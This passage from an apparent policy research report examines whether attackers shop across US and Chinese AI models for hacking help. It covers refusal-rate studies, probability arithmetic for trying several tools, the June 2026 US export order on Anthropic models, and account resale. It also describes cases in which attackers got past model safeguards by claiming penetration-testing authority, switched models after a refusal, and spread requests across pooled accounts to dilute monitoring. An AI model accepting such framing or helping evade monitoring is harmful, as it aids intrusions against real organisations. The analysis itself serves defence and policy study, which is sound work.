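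These results show that Chinese models can refuse narrow categories of request that match the state's priorities, including models whose weights anyone can download. If a Chinese model builds an exploit when asked, its developer probably knew how to train refusals but chose to train for other things, since China's mandatory tests concentrate on political and social content. But Liu and colleagues warn that a comparison between countries cannot show that regulation caused a difference, because models from different countries also differ in training data, design and company choices. They also found that the models that refuse most often are not necessarily the ones whose safeguards are hardest to bypass.

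The same study design would work well for hacking. A researcher could ask one model to attack a server, changing only whether the server was in China, the United States or an invented country. No test discussed here did this. If Chinese models refused only when the target was in China, that would show that their safeguards depend directly on the target's country, which the existing comparisons cannot show.

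### Small samples and incompatible scores

CAISI tested whether models refuse hacking requests in two tests, one with 30 requests and one with ten tasks. With 30 requests, each answer moves the result by more than three percentage points. Seeing no refusals in ten tasks doesn't rule out a fairly high refusal rate. A model that refuses a quarter of such tasks would refuse none of the ten about 6% of the time (0.75^10 ≈ 0.06). All ten tasks also involved the same piece of software, so the results may be a poor guide to how models respond to requests to attack a power company or steal passwords.

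Capability scores vary too. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in its report dated 8 July, and at 24% in its joint assessment with UK AISI two weeks later. A difference of two or three points between models on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one is more capable. The gap between Kimi K3 and the leading US models is far too large for this variation to explain.

Comparing refusal rates from different studies is riskier still. Young and Moody reviewed thirteen public collections of 100 to 12,662 prompts that test whether coding models refuse to write malicious code. Some consist of single requests, while others break a task into several messages or give the model tools. They also classify malware differently, and use human reviewers, automatic checks or another AI model to decide whether an answer counts as a refusal. None of the thirteen reports Fleiss' kappa or a similar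 measure of how much judges agreed beyond chance. Young and Moody conclude that the collections measure different things even when they report the same headline number. Mistral's 87% for GLM-5.3 and CAISI's 8% for the US models of 2025 therefore cannot go into one ranking.

Technical failures can be mistaken for refusals. An earlier draft of Erdem's study reported that Claude refused 42% of the time. Erdem then checked the full logs and found that overloaded servers at Anthropic had caused all of these apparent refusals. The corrected number of lasting refusals was zero. The error would have made Claude look much safer than the Chinese model.

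### The arithmetic of forum shopping

For someone who is forum shopping, the refusal rate of any single tool matters less than the chance that at least one tool complies. Let p₁ be the chance that the first tool complies, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on. If the tools' decisions are independent, the chance that all of them refuse is the product of their separate chances of refusing, and therefore:

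Chance of at least one yes = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

CAISI's 2025 figures can illustrate the effect of trying several tools, although they describe old models and requests made with a jailbreak. With three tools that each comply 8% of the time, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.92³, or about 22%. With one tool at 8% and one at 94%, it is 1 − 0.92 × 0.06, or about 94.5%, barely more than the 94% from the permissive tool alone. A user who could try only tools at 8% would need 34 of them to reach 94%.

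The tools' refusals are probably not independent, mainly because every tool receives the same request. All of them are likely to refuse an openly criminal request, but they may all accept one that sounds like routine security work. In Erdem's test, four models from four developers all accepted the same story. Developers also use similar training methods and data, so their models are likely to miss the same harmful requests. When refusals overlap like this, trying a second or third tool helps an attacker less than the formula suggests.

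Attackers also learn from refusals. Someone who has failed with one tool may present the request differently to the next, which raises the chance of success. This effect works in the opposite direction, and no published test measures which is larger.

We can still set limits on the chance that at least one tool accepts a request. The chance is lowest if the stricter tools accept only requests that the most permissive tool also accepts, in which case it equals the most permissive tool's acceptance rate. It is highest if the requests the tools accept overlap as little as possible, in which case it equals the sum of their acceptance rates, up to 100%.

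| Tools tried | Complete overlap | Independent | Least possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at 8% | 8% | 22% | 24% |
| Ten at 8% | 8% | 57% | 80% |
| One at 8%, one at 94% | 94% | 94.5% | 100% |

For a group of strict tools, the user's chance of success depends heavily on the overlap, and the 22% figure is close to the top of its range. Once a permissive tool is available, the overlap hardly matters, because the chance is at least 94%. Making the strict tool stricter would not help either, since the user would still succeed 94% of the time if it refused everything.

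The calculation so far treats an attack as one request, but a real operation needs many. If an attack has 20 steps and a tool independently accepts each one 90% of the time, the chance that it accepts all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the attacker can take each refused step to a second tool with the same acceptance rate, the chance that at least one tool accepts a given step rises to 99%, and the chance of completing all 20 rises to about 82%. This figure would also be lower if the tools tended to refuse the same steps. But switching tools can still help an attacker when both are fairly strict, and OpenAI has observed that attackers may use different models for different stages of their work.

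A model's usefulness to an attacker depends on its capability as well as its compliance. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% with its filters off. If refusals reduce GPT-5.5's results in proportion, an attacker would get more from it on average only if it complied with more than about 53% of requests (21.4 ÷ 40.7). Compliance doesn't help with tasks a model cannot do at all. For example, Kimi K3's failure to refuse would not have helped an attacker who needed code execution on hardened browser software in July 2026, because the model could not achieve it.

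A determined attacker can therefore get as much help with a task as the most permissive capable tool provides. Several open-weight models are already capable and permissive enough to help with scanning a network or exploiting a known flaw in neglected software, as were the older US models in Erdem's experiment. For the most difficult attacks, the attacker must either get past the filters on a leading US model or wait for an open-weight model to catch up, which on the estimates above has recently taken between four and seven months.

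## US limits on who may use its models, and the resale of access

Attackers who need more capability than open-weight models offer need access to a leading US model, and both the companies and the US government restrict it. Anthropic and OpenAI do not serve China. In June 2026 the government went further and, for 18 days, required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two strongest models. Some users took up a new Chinese model that month, but Chinese models were already gaining users because they cost less. Resellers in China also sell cheap access to US models, which hides the real users from the companies that are supposed to monitor them.

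### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted defenders. The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later judged that this technique had exposed no ability unique to its strongest models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration believed Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns.

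On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that this included foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Older Claude models stayed available.

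In a letter seen by a Reuters reporter, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* gives a different reason, officials' concern that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. Neither Reuters nor Anthropic mentions such a group, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

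The letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department often sends such letters to chip companies about specific customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The order also stretched the meaning of "export", because people who use Claude over the internet never receive a copy of the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules. A bill before Congress would grant the power Lutnick assumed he already had. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

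Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding plan on Saturday 13 June, the day after the order, and published the weights on 16 June, the release date CAISI uses. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* describes the weekend launch as unusual and suggests that Z.ai wanted to take advantage of ill feeling towards Anthropic. The order can at most have changed the timing, because a model of that size takes much longer than a day to train. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules". Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday.

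Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let government-approved organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5, which had more safeguards, stayed restricted. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access to Fable 5 resumed the next day.

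In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department restricted a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly. Officials have not publicly explained why they changed their minds between 12 and 30 June.

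### Whether users moved to Chinese models

The most detailed figures come from the model marketplace OpenRouter. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a commentary on the ban, tracks each developer's weekly share of OpenRouter's traffic. The last row below is the sum of the commentary's figures for DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax, Tencent and Z.ai.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
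|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Five Chinese developers together | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

The commentary's conclusion that GLM took Anthropic's lost share is possible, but the totals don't support it well. Chinese developers as a group held about two-thirds of the traffic both before and after the order. Z.ai's gain roughly matched losses at MiniMax, Tencent and DeepSeek, so many of its new users may have come from other Chinese models. Excitement over Fable 5's launch also contributed to Anthropic's peak share of 20.7%. Total traffic was growing, and Anthropic handled more tokens in the last week of June (5.6 trillion) than in the first (about 4.6 trillion).

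Z.ai's starting figure of zero is also misleading, because the same commentary shows an older model, GLM-5.1, handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, which would be nearly 2% of the traffic. The commentary's daily figures are more informative than its weekly ones. GLM-5.1 should have gained at once if the order had sent users looking for a Chinese replacement, but its traffic fell to 42 billion tokens on the Saturday and 36 billion on the Sunday, and was only 50 billion on the Monday. It jumped to 231 billion on Tuesday 16 June, the day Z.ai published the GLM-5.2 weights. Weekends are usually quiet, and some users may have waited a few days, but the timing fits the launch better than the order.

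The longer trend towards Chinese models also began well before June. Quartz (2026) reports that US companies on OpenRouter had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models in every week since 8 February, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025. In late July, more than three weeks after Fable 5 returned, eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) put the share at about 60%. If the order had been the main cause, the share should have levelled off or fallen once Anthropic restored access.

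Price is a simpler explanation for the trend. According to Gordon, a million output tokens cost $50 with Fable 5 and $3.48 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DigitalToday links the growing use of Chinese models to US developers' switch from flat subscriptions to per-token charges, which made customers notice their spending. Companies including Amazon, Uber and Walmart capped their staff's AI use or steered staff to cheaper models. The saving per task can be smaller than per-token prices suggest, because models differ in how many tokens they use. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens on a task for which GPT-5.5 used 16,000.

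The order may still have helped GLM-5.2 by giving it publicity and a few weeks without its strongest competitor. The order and the launch came a day apart, so nobody can separate their effects. OpenRouter's data also leaves out everyone who pays Anthropic directly, and its totals don't show whether any of the people who switched were attackers.

The limits may also have a slower effect. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Gordon, expects governments and companies to consider suppliers outside the United States until it is clear how the US government will decide which models to restrict. A Korean bank that chose GLM-5.2 for this reason would be practicing a mild form of jurisdictional arbitrage, since it would be avoiding the reach of American rules. But its aim would be a dependable supply, and it might not care what the model refuses.

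### Limits by country and ownership

The June order lasted less than three weeks, but the companies' own limits remain in place. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in mainland China or Hong Kong. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI also blocks direct use of its API from Russia and Iran.

A limit based on location alone has a gap, because a Chinese company can open an office in Singapore and sign up from there. Anthropic closed this gap on 5 September 2025. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes the new rule, which excludes any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region.

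The June order used nationality instead, so it affected a very different set of people.

| User | Anthropic's rules on country and ownership | Order of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| French engineer in Paris | Allowed | Licence needed |
| Chinese citizen at a British firm in London | Allowed | Licence needed |
| Singapore firm 60% owned by a Beijing company | Excluded | Licence needed |
| Singapore firm 40% owned by a Beijing company | Allowed | Licence needed |
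| US citizen at a US firm in Ohio | Allowed | No licence needed, but lost access anyway |

The ownership rule works best on established companies, which have shareholders on record and contracts to lose. A criminal who signs up as an individual has no owners to declare. Anthropic relies on phone numbers, payment cards and billing addresses to check individuals, and in April 2026 it began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian reports that particular uses or signs of abuse trigger the request, so most customers never see it.

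### How resale works

Chinese developers call the resellers "transfer stations". A reseller controls a pool of accounts with a US company. It takes requests from its own customers, passes them on as if they came from those accounts, and sends back the answers. The US company's terms forbid this. Chinese law also forbids running an AI service without filing it with the authorities, though Qian finds that small operators mostly go unpunished.

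Most buyers are ordinary users. Qian lists professors, students, hobbyists, individual developers and companies that build the models into their own products. They typically pay one yuan, or about 14 US cents, for usage that officially costs a dollar. A Chinese user's post on the forum LessWrong, *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, gives a similar price, a tenth to a fifth of the official one.

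Resellers can charge so little because they often don't pay full price. Some divide one subscription among many customers or use up free trials and discounts. Others use stolen payment cards, according to an investigation by Matt Lenhard that Willison (2026) summarises. Some may also sell the conversations that pass through their servers, which contain working code and could be useful for training other models. Qian reports that Chinese developers describe such sales, but that nobody has verified how common they are.

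These discounts give buyers in China less reason to choose a Chinese model on price. At a tenth of the official price, a million tokens of Fable 5 output would cost $5, not much more than the $3.48 that DeepSeek charges for V4 Pro.

However, buyers may not get the model they paid for. Zhang and colleagues found 17 resale services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them. The researchers compared answers from three of the services with those of the official models. Of the 24 model connections they checked, 11 failed a test designed to recognise a model by its answers. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

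The resold models also varied in safety. Some scored slightly lower than the official ones on a measure of harmful answers, while others scored nearly twice as high. A buyer who believes that an American company's safeguards apply may therefore be using a different model with weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues looked at services that researchers use and did not study hackers, so their results can't show how many attackers buy resold access.

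### Why pooled accounts are hard to monitor

Resale mainly weakens identity checks and account monitoring, because the real model's refusals and filters still run. For example, a reseller might have 100 accounts and 2,000 customers, one of whom is planning a break-in that needs 500 requests. If those requests are spread evenly, each account carries five of them, mixed with the ordinary coding of about 20 other people, so no single account looks like an attacker's.

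This matters because monitoring depends on patterns. Anthropic said that sustained activity exposed the GTG-1002 campaign, and a large pool would have diluted that activity. The company can also search for patterns across accounts, which is how it caught a network producing spam. But spammers send many similar requests, and Qian expects it to be much harder to find an attacker who deliberately makes each request look different and harmless.

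Bans don't work well either. If Anthropic closes one of the 100 accounts, the reseller replaces it and the attacker keeps access. Identity checks also fail, because the person who passed the check is not the person using the account. Qian reports that some suppliers recruit people in poorer countries to complete the checks in person. Stolen accounts are even harder to spot because they have a real customer's history and a valid payment method. Attackers use this market, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre mentioned illicitly resold access when it reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks in November 2026.

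The reseller can see what the US company can't, including who paid and what they asked. Investigators could in principle use those records, but they would first have to find the operator, who is usually anonymous and whose service often doesn't last long. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they wrote up their results.

### The false-account allegations

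In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese AI laboratories of using false accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. It alleged that one network had managed more than 20,000 such accounts. On 23 April the White House warned in a memo that Chinese organisations were running "industrial-scale" campaigns of this kind against US models through tens of thousands of accounts. OpenAI has made similar accusations, and the companies accused include DeepSeek. Neither Gordon nor Qian reports a reply from any of the accused.

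Qian thinks Anthropic and the White House both misread the market. They treat the networks of accounts as something a few laboratories set up to extract US models, while Qian describes a much larger trade that mostly serves ordinary developers. On this view, a network of 20,000 accounts isn't proof of distillation by itself, since a big reseller would need many accounts anyway. Both explanations can be right, because a laboratory could buy access from the same resellers as everyone else, or buy conversations the resellers have stored without ever sending a request to Claude. Anthropic's traffic records would help settle the matter, but outsiders don't have them.

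Customers in this trade have capable, cheap models in their own country, yet they break an American company's rules to use a more closely monitored American product. This suggests that they aren't looking for weaker rules. Gordon reports that DeepSeek estimated it was three to six months behind the leading models, and that gap is reason enough for many developers to prefer Claude.

### Do the limits help?

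Limits on access are most useful when the restricted model has abilities that excluded people can't get elsewhere. The best open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind the leading models at hacking, so keeping attackers away from a leading US model for that long gives defenders time to find and fix flaws first. Resale weakens these limits but doesn't remove them, because an attacker who uses a reseller has to trust an anonymous operator who can read every request, swap the model or disappear.

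*Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a letter to the government in which more than 100 security experts opposed the June order. They doubted that Anthropic's models were special enough to justify it, calling the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They also warned that taking away the best defensive tools could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. Some signatories use these tools in their work, so they had a stake in the outcome. But the order did take Mythos 5 away from defenders in allied countries, and nothing suggests that it slowed attackers who were using other models.

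Country limits can also reduce how much misuse a company sees. The GTG-1002 operators used Claude even though Anthropic did not serve China, and Anthropic caught them through monitoring. If the limit had kept them out, they might have run a Chinese model on their own machines, where Anthropic could not have watched them or warned their targets. That model would have been weaker, but nobody has measured how much of the campaign a weaker model could have carried out, so it is unclear whether the result would have been better.

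Some people who leave a US service may move to Z.ai's own service or to an American company that hosts GLM, where their use can still be monitored. The greatest loss of visibility therefore comes from those who self-host. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that the United States should compete with Chinese open-weight models by regularly releasing its own strong ones. That might win back developers who want a cheap American model, but attackers could download it too.

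The case for exclusion therefore depends on the task. On routine work, exclusion hinders an attacker little, and the US company loses its chance to notice the attack. On the hardest exploits, it still denies the attacker valuable help. A rule based on nationality treats both kinds of work alike and also shuts out foreign defenders. Verified access for professionals is closer to the right distinction, because it restricts the dangerous tasks and lets people qualify by showing who they are and what they are authorised to test.

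## An attacker who tried US coding tools and settled on DeepSeek

In July 2026 security researchers described a hacker in Zhuhai, in southern China, who had set up Claude Code and Codex through a proxy but ran automated attacks with DeepSeek. The evidence only partly supports the explanation that American models refused and a Chinese one complied. OpenAI refused some requests, but no record of a refusal by Claude survives. DeepSeek also had other attractions for someone in China, including a direct connection and a low price.

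### What the exposed server contained

Unit 42, the threat research team of the US security company Palo Alto Networks, learned of the operation because the attacker's AI agent made a mistake. After receiving a command over Telegram, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home folder, which exposed the whole folder to the internet. Unit 42 could read the attacker's tool settings, target lists, command history and logs of the agent's work. Its researchers believe the attacker was independent and had no link to a state, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

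The agent ran on Hermes Agent, an open-source framework from the US company Nous Research that can be used as the harness for any model. The operator had also set up three coding tools.

| Tool | Models | Connection | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | DeepSeek | Directly to DeepSeek's API | Logs of an automated attack session |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | Third-party proxy | Settings and a list of trusted folders, but no conversations |
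| Claude Code | Opus | Third-party proxy | Ten entries in three sessions, all model checks, connection tests or a request to install software |
| Qwen Code | Qwen, GLM-5, Kimi, MiniMax | Directly to Alibaba's API | Two sessions |

The operator had emptied some folders and set Codex not to store its responses, so a missing log doesn't mean nothing happened. This matters most for Codex because the operator had given it full access to folders used for developing exploits, and Unit 42 calls the correlation between those folders and the successful attacks "notable". Codex may have helped with attacks that worked, even though OpenAI refused some of the operator's requests.

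### What DeepSeek attempted

Unit 42 reconstructed one automated session, from 7 May 2026. It recovered the operator's initial task and no further instructions.

1. DeepSeek picked a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and downloaded public attack code. It found 84 installations online, but the attack failed because the vulnerable target lacked a setting that the attack needed.
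2. It judged Langflow a poor target, compared ten families of products by how many installations were exposed, and moved on to n8n, a program for automating office tasks.
3. From about 25,000 exposed n8n systems in China, it sampled roughly 100 and probed about 40. Three ran vulnerable versions, but the attack needed a page open to anyone and the pages it found required a login. It scanned more than 50 others without success, and the log ends there.

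Unit 42 says DeepSeek did target analysis in minutes that would have taken hundreds of hours by hand. That seems to overstate the time saved, since attackers have long used scripts to scan for vulnerable software versions. DeepSeek's more notable ability was deciding which product to try next after a failure.

All the confirmed break-ins came from campaigns that Unit 42 classes as manual. The operator took data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix network equipment and ran commands on 11 servers used for data analysis. They also returned over several days to a government body in Malaysia. In total, they tried to exploit more than 460 targets, plus an unknown number on a list they had deleted. Andy Piazza, who directs Unit 42's threat research, told IT Brew, "Overall, they weren't very successful."

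The automated campaigns therefore produced no confirmed break-in, even though DeepSeek did not refuse to attack. Unit 42 stresses that the attacks narrowly failed and that less carefully configured systems would have been vulnerable. That is fair, but a more permissive model would not have helped where the exploit could not bypass a login page.

### Whether refusals caused the switch

Unit 42 found no log in which a US model rejects a task and the operator then gives the same task to DeepSeek.

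OpenAI supplied part of the missing evidence when it told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies. The operator kept trying, and OpenAI's systems flagged and disabled an account that the company believes was linked to the campaign, before Unit 42 shared its findings. But the published report doesn't date the refusals or describe the requests. If the refusals came after 7 May, they cannot explain why the operator was already using DeepSeek that day.

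The operator could also have left Codex because the account was disabled, which would make account monitoring at least as important as refusals. But the operator used a proxy, so the account may have belonged to the proxy's owner, who could have replaced it.

The Claude Code evidence is even weaker. The operator didn't ask for help with an attack in any of the ten entries, so Claude had nothing to refuse. The operator may have deleted other sessions, or may have expected a refusal and not asked. If the operator expected a refusal, Anthropic's safeguards would have influenced the choice of DeepSeek, but the entries wouldn't show it.

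Unit 42 concludes that the US companies' controls "likely" limited the operator and that this "likely" led them to the most permissive model. It also says the brief trials are consistent with someone comparing the tools on the market, which people do even when no tool has refused them. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, leaves out these qualifications and describes Western platforms as refusing offensive tasks, which in Claude's case goes beyond the evidence.

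Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which analyses prompt logs that attackers left behind, describes a much clearer case of someone switching models after a refusal. A Spanish-speaking attacker asked an AI agent to look for flaws in small apps that run inside Telegram. The model refused, and the attacker spent a long time trying to persuade it before switching to one that didn't refuse. The second model did the work quickly, and the agent then copied a database of more than 1,300 users. This is forum shopping, but Talos does not say which countries the two models came from, so it can't be counted as jurisdictional arbitrage.

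Talos also found that most attackers never needed to switch tools. They usually told the model that they owned the target or had permission, and it complied. If that worked as often for the Zhuhai operator, refusals alone would be a weaker explanation for why the operator gave up on US tools.

### Other reasons to choose DeepSeek

**Ease of connection** fits the surviving evidence well. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI serves mainland China, so someone in Zhuhai needs a workaround to use their tools, even for innocent work. Nearly everything left in the Claude Code history is about whether the connection worked, while DeepSeek and Alibaba's service needed no proxy. If the proxy was unreliable, that would be a good reason to stop using Claude to run an unattended agent. However, Unit 42 doesn't report whether the connection tests failed, and it explains the proxy differently, as a way to make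 the operator harder to trace.

**Price** is a plausible reason for the choice, but Unit 42 recovered no bills or comments about cost. Unit 42 suggests that the operator let DeepSeek narrow the list of targets to save computing resources, which would fit a small budget. DeepSeek was much cheaper than Claude in UK AISI's tests, but resellers offer discounted access to US models, and nobody knows what this operator paid.

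Fear of being logged explains some of the operator's precautions but not the choice of DeepSeek. With the US tools, the operator used a proxy and stopped the programs from sending or storing some data. With DeepSeek, they connected directly to the company's own servers in China, where it could inspect their requests and report them to the authorities. The automated attacks targeted systems in China, which gave Chinese police an obvious reason to investigate. Someone mainly worried about being logged could have run DeepSeek's downloadable weights on rented computers. The operator may still have feared American companies more than Chinese ones, or may have been careless.

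Language is the weakest explanation for the choice of DeepSeek. The operator speaks Chinese, but Chinese-speaking attackers have used Claude extensively, and Talos found people working with AI tools in Turkish, Spanish, Portuguese and French. Unit 42 quotes the DeepSeek session in English, although it may have translated the passages.

The operator may have chosen DeepSeek because they already had an account and working code for it. Unit 42 doesn't discuss this explanation, but its report contains evidence for it. The operator maintained a separate program that collected news of software flaws from 17 sources and used DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones. A search tool they had added to Hermes Agent also relied on DeepSeek. It isn't clear, however, whether these projects came before or after the trials of US tools.

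Weak safeguards could still be one reason the operator settled on DeepSeek. Ease of connection cannot explain the choice, because the operator had also configured Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, which were all as easy to reach from Zhuhai. In Mistral's test, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused far fewer openly malicious requests than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. But it is also cheap, and Unit 42 doesn't say which DeepSeek version the operator used. Price, habit and weak safeguards could each explain the choice, and one person's files aren't enough to tell which of them mattered.

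Unlike the laboratory tests, this case provides evidence about DeepSeek's hosted service. The operator did not need to download the weights, because DeepSeek's own API handled a session that searched for vulnerable systems and tried to break into them. Unit 42 reports no refusal, warning or ban by DeepSeek, and any filters the company runs did not stop the session. The framework included a jailbreaking feature, but Unit 42 lists it only as available, so it is unclear whether the operator needed it to get DeepSeek to comply.

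### State-affiliated groups and DeepSeek

In August 2026 the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 reported a wider preference for DeepSeek among Chinese hackers. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports that TeamT5 found state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malware. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". Li said hackers also want Western models, but that those models' stricter safeguards take much more effort to get around.

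This is stronger evidence for the role of safeguards than the Zhuhai case, because TeamT5 has followed several groups and obtained scripts and logs from their operations. One group used DeepSeek to write exploits, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. Still, Li is interpreting the hackers' behaviour, and the story doesn't quote any hackers explaining their choice of model.

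TeamT5's researchers also attributed DeepSeek's popularity to its performance, low running cost and ease of customisation. Open weights make that customisation possible, and some American models have them too. The researchers had seen no attack involving Kimi K3, which they think is too expensive for hackers to run. Kimi K3 had attempted offensive work in the US and British tests, so weak safeguards alone were evidently not enough to attract these groups. This comparison is tentative because Moonshot's planned release date for Kimi K3's weights was only a month earlier.

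Chinese hackers also kept using American tools. A group that TeamT5 calls Slime22 broke into a Taiwanese technology company, posed as an engineer running security tests, and used Claude Code to move between the company's systems. The security company CyCraft found that a Chinese startup selling hacking software had asked ChatGPT for help decrypting a stolen database of Signal messages during an attack on a Western think tank. In a discussion of groups linked to China and North Korea, Google reports that UNC2814 told Gemini, Google's model, to act as a senior security auditor. These attackers could talk their way past the safeguards on US models, at least for some tasks.

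Some operators combine the two countries' products. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, describes a June 2026 campaign that compromised government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and two companies in Taiwan. Claude Code ran the commands and kept the sessions going, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did the reasoning. Users can connect Claude Code to another company's model, so the operators may have used only Anthropic's program, without its Claude models. If so, they had the convenience of an American tool and avoided the safeguards on the American model. ARTEX, a Chinese-made hacking tool, also makes it easy to mix models.

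### What a rise in attacks shows about cause

TeamT5's figure measures the rise in attacks after the groups adopted AI. The OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), another AI-generated summary, turns this into the much stronger claim that hackers doubled their attacks by using DeepSeek. But TeamT5's researchers said they could not always identify which model the groups had used.

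The published finding gives neither the number of attacks nor the period compared. Chinese attacks may have been increasing anyway. *Cyber menu 2025*, from Estonia's state cybersecurity authority (RIA), notes that Taiwan reported a doubling of Chinese attacks in January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 that same month, so R1 can hardly have caused that increase.

A comparison with similar groups that did not adopt AI would help. Suppose groups using AI went from 50 attacks to 110, while the others went from 50 to 90. AI would then explain only about 20 of the first set's 60 extra attacks, since the other groups added 40 without it. Even this comparison could mislead, because groups that are hiring people and taking on more targets may also be quicker to adopt new tools.

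It also matters whether TeamT5 counted failed attempts as attacks. Automated attempts take little effort, so they can double without a similar rise in successful break-ins. The Zhuhai operator's agent probed dozens of systems in one session and got into none of them.

AI probably contributed to the increase, since the logs show groups using it for work that would otherwise have taken staff time. But even if AI caused the whole increase, that would not prove that DeepSeek's weak safeguards were responsible. The groups might have saved nearly as much time by using Claude Code and falsely claiming to be testing security, as Slime22 did. To estimate the effect of safeguards, researchers would need to know how often US models refused these groups, and how much work the groups then abandoned or moved to DeepSeek.

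## ARTEX: a Chinese-made hacking tool that runs on any country's model

ARTEX is a program that automates break-ins using whichever AI model its user chooses. Its users' choices are therefore broader evidence of what attackers prefer than one hacker's files in Zhuhai. In November 2026 the FBI reported that Chinese models were the most common choice on attackers' installations and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. It attributed this to the models' capability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards against requests framed as penetration testing. Any one of these could have been enough, and many ARTEX users appear to be Chinese speakers who might have chosen a Chinese model anyway.

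### How ARTEX works

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX in July 2026 on GitHub, an American site for sharing code. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, names the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. The developer said the tool was for authorised security testing. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) describes how it runs:

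1. The operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective.
2. A planner agent divides the objective into tasks.
3. Worker agents carry out the tasks with security tools.
4. The framework records what the agents find, and how far they have got, in a shared graph.

The operator has little to do after the first step. The FBI alert *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

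ARTEX sends its requests to an outside model provider. The FBI lists Claude and GPT as frontier models that ARTEX can use, and puts DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi in a second group of "open-source or Chinese-origin" models. The second group is not entirely Chinese, since the American company xAI makes Grok.

ARTEX's developer requires that testing be authorised but can't enforce this, because operators run the tool on their own servers. Any refusal, filter or account check therefore has to come from whichever model and host the operator has connected.

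### Copies after the withdrawal

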